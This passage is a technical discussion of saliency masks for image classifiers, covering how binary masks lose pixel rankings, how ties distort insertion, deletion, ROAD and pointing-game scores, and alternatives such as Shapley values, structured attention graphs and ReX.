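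In a real classifier, the effect of hiding one region depends on what else is visible, so counting how many runs remove each region can rank the regions in the wrong order. Suppose a photograph of a bicycle scores 1. Hiding the frame lowers the score to 0.4, hiding one wheel changes nothing, and hiding both wheels lowers it to 0. If all three parts are the same size and removing each one carries a penalty of $L$, the best mask at $L = 0.5$ removes only the frame. At $L = 0.3$ and $L = 0.2$, it removes both wheels and leaves the frame visible, because the score is already 0. Each wheel is therefore removed in two of the three runs and the frame in only one, even though the frame is the only part that lowers the score when hidden alone.

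### What an intermediate mask value measures

Real masks do contain values between 0 and 1, at smoothed edges, in unfinished runs, and where the score responds nonlinearly to the mask. In Meaningful Perturbation and extremal perturbations, these values reflect how much each pixel was blurred, not grades of its salience.

The amount of blur needed depends on texture as well as importance. With a full blur width of 10 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels loses nine-tenths of its contrast at a mask value of 0.66. A pattern that repeats every 20 pixels needs a value of 0.32 to lose as much, and one that repeats every 40 pixels keeps 29% of its contrast even at 0. If the classifier relied on all three equally, the map $1-m$ could still rank them by coarseness, with values of about 0.34, 0.68 and 1, because blurring the finest pattern further has little benefit and increases the size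 penalty.

Fong and Vedaldi used mask values as grades to test whether animals' faces matter more than their feet. In 3,558 images from 76 animal classes, with eyes and feet marked, they averaged the mask over a 5 by 5 pixel window around each mark. In all 76 classes, the masks removed more around the eyes than around the feet. The ratio of the feet's mask values to the eyes' was 3.82 for tigers and 1.07 for bison. The direction is credible because it holds for every class, and an average over many nearly binary masks mostly reflects how often they remove a part. But the ratio doesn't mean that a tiger's eyes matter 3.82 times as much as its feet. The window is also smaller than one 8-pixel mask cell, so the result applies to the area around the eyes, not the eyes alone.

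*SSplain* (2025), a method for retinal images of premature infants, similarly uses zero for pixels that don't matter and positive values to rank the rest. This ranking has the same weakness unless a separate test confirms it.

### Adding up masks of several sizes

The pointing game needs the most salient point in a map, and a binary mask doesn't have one. Fong and colleagues therefore ran extremal perturbations at four mask areas and added up the masks. The areas were 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% of the image for PASCAL, and 1.8, 2.5, 5 and 10% for COCO, where objects are smaller. They then smoothed the sum with a Gaussian whose width was 9% of the image's shorter side.

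If the four PASCAL masks are nested, their sum has five levels, from 0 to 4. On a 224-pixel image, about 1,250 pixels share the top value, and smoothing determines which of them becomes the maximum. Smoothing also weakens small masks more than large ones. The Gaussian has a standard deviation of 20 pixels, about the radius of a round mask covering 2.5% of the image. It lowers the centre of such a mask to 0.39, while the centre of a 20% mask stays at 0.98. Suppose the two smaller masks mark one place and the two larger ones another. Both places have a value of 2 before smoothing, but afterwards the place marked by the larger masks has 1.84 and the other has 1.01. The smaller masks should contain the strongest evidence, so smoothing favours the wrong place.

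The conversion adds several settings to a method that was meant to have few: the number of areas, their values, any threshold applied before adding, the weight of each mask in the sum, and the smoothing width. The areas also have to suit the kernel, because with the default kernel in the released code, one active cell covers 3.3% of the image, more than the two smallest target areas used for COCO. Scoring adds a distance tolerance. In its documentation for the code, Facebook Research counts a point as a hit if it lies within 15 pixels of the object, and averages the results for extremal perturbations over three runs.

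*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) tests this kind of sweep more directly. Its method limits the sum of the mask values to $k$, fills the rest of the image with random noise, and minimises the squared change in the classifier's output. At each step, it uses the current gradient to approximate this objective linearly, finds the mask within the limit that minimises the approximation, and moves the current mask part of the way towards it. The mask always stays within the limit, so there is no penalty weight to tune.

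On MNIST's handwritten digits, a mask made for one size changed the output little at that size but did worse at others. The average of masks for several sizes came close to the best single mask at each size. On STL-10's colour photographs, Macdonald and colleagues averaged masks for 15 sizes, from 1.3% to 33% of the input values. The average contains no ranking beyond the largest mask, and they give this as the reason the output changed erratically when the test kept between 30% and 70% of the values.

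They also optimised an ordering directly, using a matrix that assigns each pixel to a rank. This version did best on MNIST, where an image has 784 pixels and the matrix about 615,000 entries. They left it out of the STL-10 test because the matrix would have had about 23 billion entries. Both tests used only 50 images and measured the quantity that the method minimises, which gives it an advantage over methods with other objectives.

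### Rising scores do not make masks nest

Adding up masks of different sizes ranks pixels by importance only if each mask contains the smaller ones. Fong and colleagues describe larger areas as revealing the image "in order of decreasing importance", but they optimise each mask independently, so the 10% mask may leave out parts of the image that the 5% mask kept.

On 98.45% of images, larger masks up to the chosen area never scored lower than smaller ones, but this doesn't mean that the larger masks contain the smaller ones. In the bicycle example, the best deletion mask with room for one part covers the frame and lowers the score by 0.6, while the best mask with room for two parts covers the wheels and lowers it by 1. Together the masks cover all three parts without overlapping, so their sum gives each part the same value.

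Macdonald and colleagues provide some evidence that nesting is common. In their examples, larger masks mostly added pixels to those the smaller masks had selected. For a photograph of a monkey, the small masks covered parts of the face and body, and larger ones added more of the body and the tail. This judgement is based on a few pictures from datasets simpler than ImageNet. Their runs also had nothing like a new random blur or jitter each time, which could have led them to select different regions.

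The share of the smaller mask that lies inside the larger one measures how well two masks from the same image nest. A random mask covering 5% of the image would have about 10% of its pixels inside a mask covering 10%, while perfect nesting gives 100%. If the share is low, the separate masks are more informative than their sum.

### How ties distort evaluation scores

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the pixels. When pixels tie, their order depends on the sorting function. Many functions leave them in storage order, which usually runs row by row from the top of the image. A binary map of a dog on a lawn could then get a good score just because the evaluator removed the sky first.

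Ties inside the mask matter more when the mask is large. Suppose a mask keeps 20% of the image and the class probability rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 as the evaluator inserts those pixels in arbitrary order. This part of the curve adds 0.09 to the insertion score. If the most important pixels came first and the probability reached 0.9 after 5% of the image, this part would add 0.16. The 0.07 difference is twice the gap between RISE and LIME on ResNet-50.

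With a small mask, the order of the discarded pixels matters more. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that inserting the $k$ most important pixels produces the same image as removing all the others, provided the fill is the same. If a mask keeps 2% of the image and the evaluator removes pixels from the least salient upward, stopping at 90%, it removes only pixels that the mask had already discarded. Trędowicz and colleagues use this test for SEAMS, so if their masks are this small, the score shows that the mask and some of the faint pixels around it preserve the answer, but it doesn't measure the ranking inside the mask.

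A large step size can also hide the ranking. *Playing the network backward* (2026) removes 1,568 pixels at a time, or 3.1% of a 224×224 image. A mask covering 2% of the image would disappear in the first step, whatever the order of its pixels.

ROAD is sensitive to ties in a different way, because its fill gives higher scores when the kept pixels are scattered. If a mask covers 2% of the image and the test keeps 10%, four-fifths of the kept pixels come from outside the mask, where all pixels are tied. Breaking the ties at random scatters these pixels over the whole image, which raises the score. Breaking them in row order keeps a solid strip along one edge, which raises the score much less.

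The pointing game has the same problem. *Playing the network backward* counts a hit if any of the tied maxima lies inside the object. Under this rule, a map with the same value everywhere always scores a hit. A mask with 30% of its pixels on the object also scores a hit, even though a randomly chosen maximum would land there only 30% of the time. Averaging the tied positions, as in the 2017 paper, can put the point in the gap between two objects.

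An evaluator can repeat the sorting with about 20 random orders for the tied pixels and report the mean and range. A fairer test for a binary mask is to keep exactly the region it selects, record the score, and compare that score with the scores of other masks of the same area.

### SEAMS after 50 to 500 steps

Trędowicz and colleagues measured how run length affects SEAMS on 100 images. For the two ROAD columns, they kept the highest-ranked pixels and recorded the class probability. The last column is the area under the curve when pixels are replaced with a constant, starting with the least salient. Higher is better in all three columns.

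| Steps | Seconds per image | ROAD, 10% kept | ROAD, 20% kept | Least salient removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 64.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 79.7 | 83.9 | 66.5 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| 500 | 49.4 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 68.3 |

The learning rates support Trędowicz and colleagues' explanation that sparser masks rank fewer pixels. Each pixel's free number starts at 0 and moves by at most about 0.05 per step, so after 50 steps it lies between −2.5 and 2.5. The highest mask value is then at most about 33 times the lowest, and many pixels still have distinct values. After 500 steps the free numbers can be ten times as far apart, which pushes the mask values of discarded pixels so close to 0 that their order depends on tiny differences.

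The scores stay level up to 200 steps, though, by which point the size budget could already have fallen to about 4% of the image. Pixels therefore seem to keep a useful order for some time after the mask drops them. ROAD scores may also be too high for the short runs, because unfinished masks are noisier and more scattered. Of the four lengths tested, 200 steps is the best compromise, with nearly the highest ROAD scores and the highest score in the last column.

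For these tests, Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS three times per image and took the median at each pixel. With binary masks the median is a majority vote, so the result is also binary. This removes speckle well. If each run keeps a background pixel by chance 10% of the time, the median keeps it only 2.8% of the time. The mean of the three masks would give four levels instead of two, but it would leave more speckle.

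### Several sufficient regions

A single ranking also can't show that a classification has alternative explanations. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for these alternatives on VGGNet, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their beam search used a 7 by 7 grid and a threshold of 90% of the original class probability, and started from the patches a saliency map ranks highest.

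The search found a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, or 20% of the area, for about 80% of the images. Taking patches in the order given by Grad-CAM or I-GOS produced a set that small for only about 50%. These figures are for a black fill. With a blurred fill, the search found sufficient sets within the same size limit for more images.

The number of separate regions in a typical image is less clear. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two per image if regions may not overlap and about five if they may share one patch. But in their own breakdown, 79% of images have exactly one region in the first case and 59% in the second, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. The breakdown is probably the better guide, because it also has 31% of images with two to five regions that share at most one patch, which agrees with the later figure of about 30%. If so, most images have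 one region at this resolution, and a substantial minority have several.

Shitole and colleagues display the alternatives in a structured attention graph. The top level shows up to three sufficient sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. The next level shows versions of each set with one patch removed, each labelled with its class probability, and the graph continues downwards until the probability falls below 40%. The graph adds grades to a binary explanation, because each drop in probability shows how much the removed patch matters within its set.

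They tested the graphs on 60 students, who saw ten pairs of partly hidden images and predicted which image in each pair the classifier would score higher. Students with a graph got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS maps, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and the 5 expected from guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) adds that average accuracy was 57% without any explanation, so the heatmaps did not help. The task suited the graphs, which list the effects of hiding patches and highlighted the relevant entries when a student clicked on an answer, but people also expect to answer this kind of question with a saliency map. Students with graphs took longer, and their scores dropped when the researchers removed either the clicking or the lower levels of the graph.

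Each patch can also be graded by the share of sufficient sets that contain it. If the search has found every sufficient set, a patch that appears in all of them is necessary, because no sufficient set remains without it. A search that keeps only a few candidates can't guarantee that it has found them all. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a blurred fill and runs the same kind of search on superpixels, so the sets can follow the outlines of parts.

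### Comparing the ways to recover a ranking

| Remedy | What the grade measures | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the mask size | At how many sizes the mask includes the pixel | One full run per size | Masks may not nest |
| Average over seeds | How often the runs agree | One full run per seed | No grades if the runs agree |
| Stop early | How consistently the gradients favoured the pixel | None | Depends on the optimiser and the start |
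| Keep the soft values | How much of the fill the pixel received | None | Mixes importance with texture |
| Measure each part | How much the score changes without the part | One classifier run per part | Depends on how the user divides the mask |

Averaging masks over seeds is the least suitable way to measure importance. In the four-pixel example, every seed gives the same mask, so the average still shows three equal pixels. On real images, the average mostly shows which parts of the mask are stable across seeds.

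Once a binary mask is available, measuring each part is usually the best choice. In the four-pixel example, hiding one pixel at a time gives the exact weights in four runs of the classifier. When evidence is redundant, the measurement has to start from the masked image, because hiding one wheel of the intact bicycle doesn't change the score. If the deletion mask has hidden both wheels, restoring either one raises the score from 0 to 1.

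If the region has about eight parts or fewer, a user can score every combination of them, which takes 256 runs for eight parts. Each part's grade is then the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the parts could be added. This average is the Shapley value from game theory. For the bicycle it is 0.4 for the frame and 0.3 for each wheel, so the frame correctly ranks first, whereas the sweep over size weights ranked it last. The grades still depend on the fill, and a larger part can score higher for its size alone, so comparing parts of unequal size takes care.

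Other methods rank the pixels first and derive the binary region from the ranking, so the grades are never lost. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) uses ReX, which ranks pixels by causal responsibility. In the standard definition, a pixel's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this pixel alters the outcome. If either of two regions is enough for the label, each has responsibility 1/2, whereas simple occlusion would give both 0. ReX then adds pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original label. Exact responsibility takes too long to compute for images, so both the ranking and the region are approximate.

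Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce the ranking in a single pass. Sorting is hard to optimise because a small change in a pixel's value either leaves the order unchanged or makes two pixels swap places abruptly. They replace it with a soft assignment of pixels to ranks, based on how close each value $a_i$ is to each of the evenly spaced target values $p_j$:

$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2$$

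The method adds random noise to these numbers and rescales them until every row and column sums to 1. Adding up the first $k$ ranks gives a soft mask of the top $k$ regions, and the network is trained to improve the insertion and deletion scores of these masks. To keep the matrix small, the method ranks regions of a grid during training and varies the grid's resolution. Schinagl and colleagues report better scores and sharper maps than earlier methods, especially on transformers. But the evaluation uses the same scores that the network is trained to improve, and maps optimised for insertion can create evidence, so the network's rankings need the black-image test.

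### When a binary answer is enough

Some questions have a yes-or-no answer for each pixel, so a binary mask suits them better than a graded map. Testing whether a classifier can recognise a bird from its head alone, for example, requires a definite region to keep. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses minimal sufficient pixel sets to create altered medical images, and an editing program needs a definite set of pixels that it may change. A graded map would need a threshold before it could be used for either task.

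*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines its explanations as sets of pixels. A sufficient set preserves the label when everything else is hidden, and hiding a necessary set changes the label. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary, and contains no smaller set that is also both. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label, one dog is a sufficient set, but a complete set must include pixels from both dogs. Checking whether a watermark could have produced the label requires a sufficient set, while removing all traces of a person from an image requires a necessary one.

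A binary region should still come with the classifier's confidence score, because the regions ReX finds preserve the top label but sometimes with very low confidence. A region that keeps the label at a probability of 0.1 looks as certain as one that keeps it at 0.9 when both are white shapes on black.
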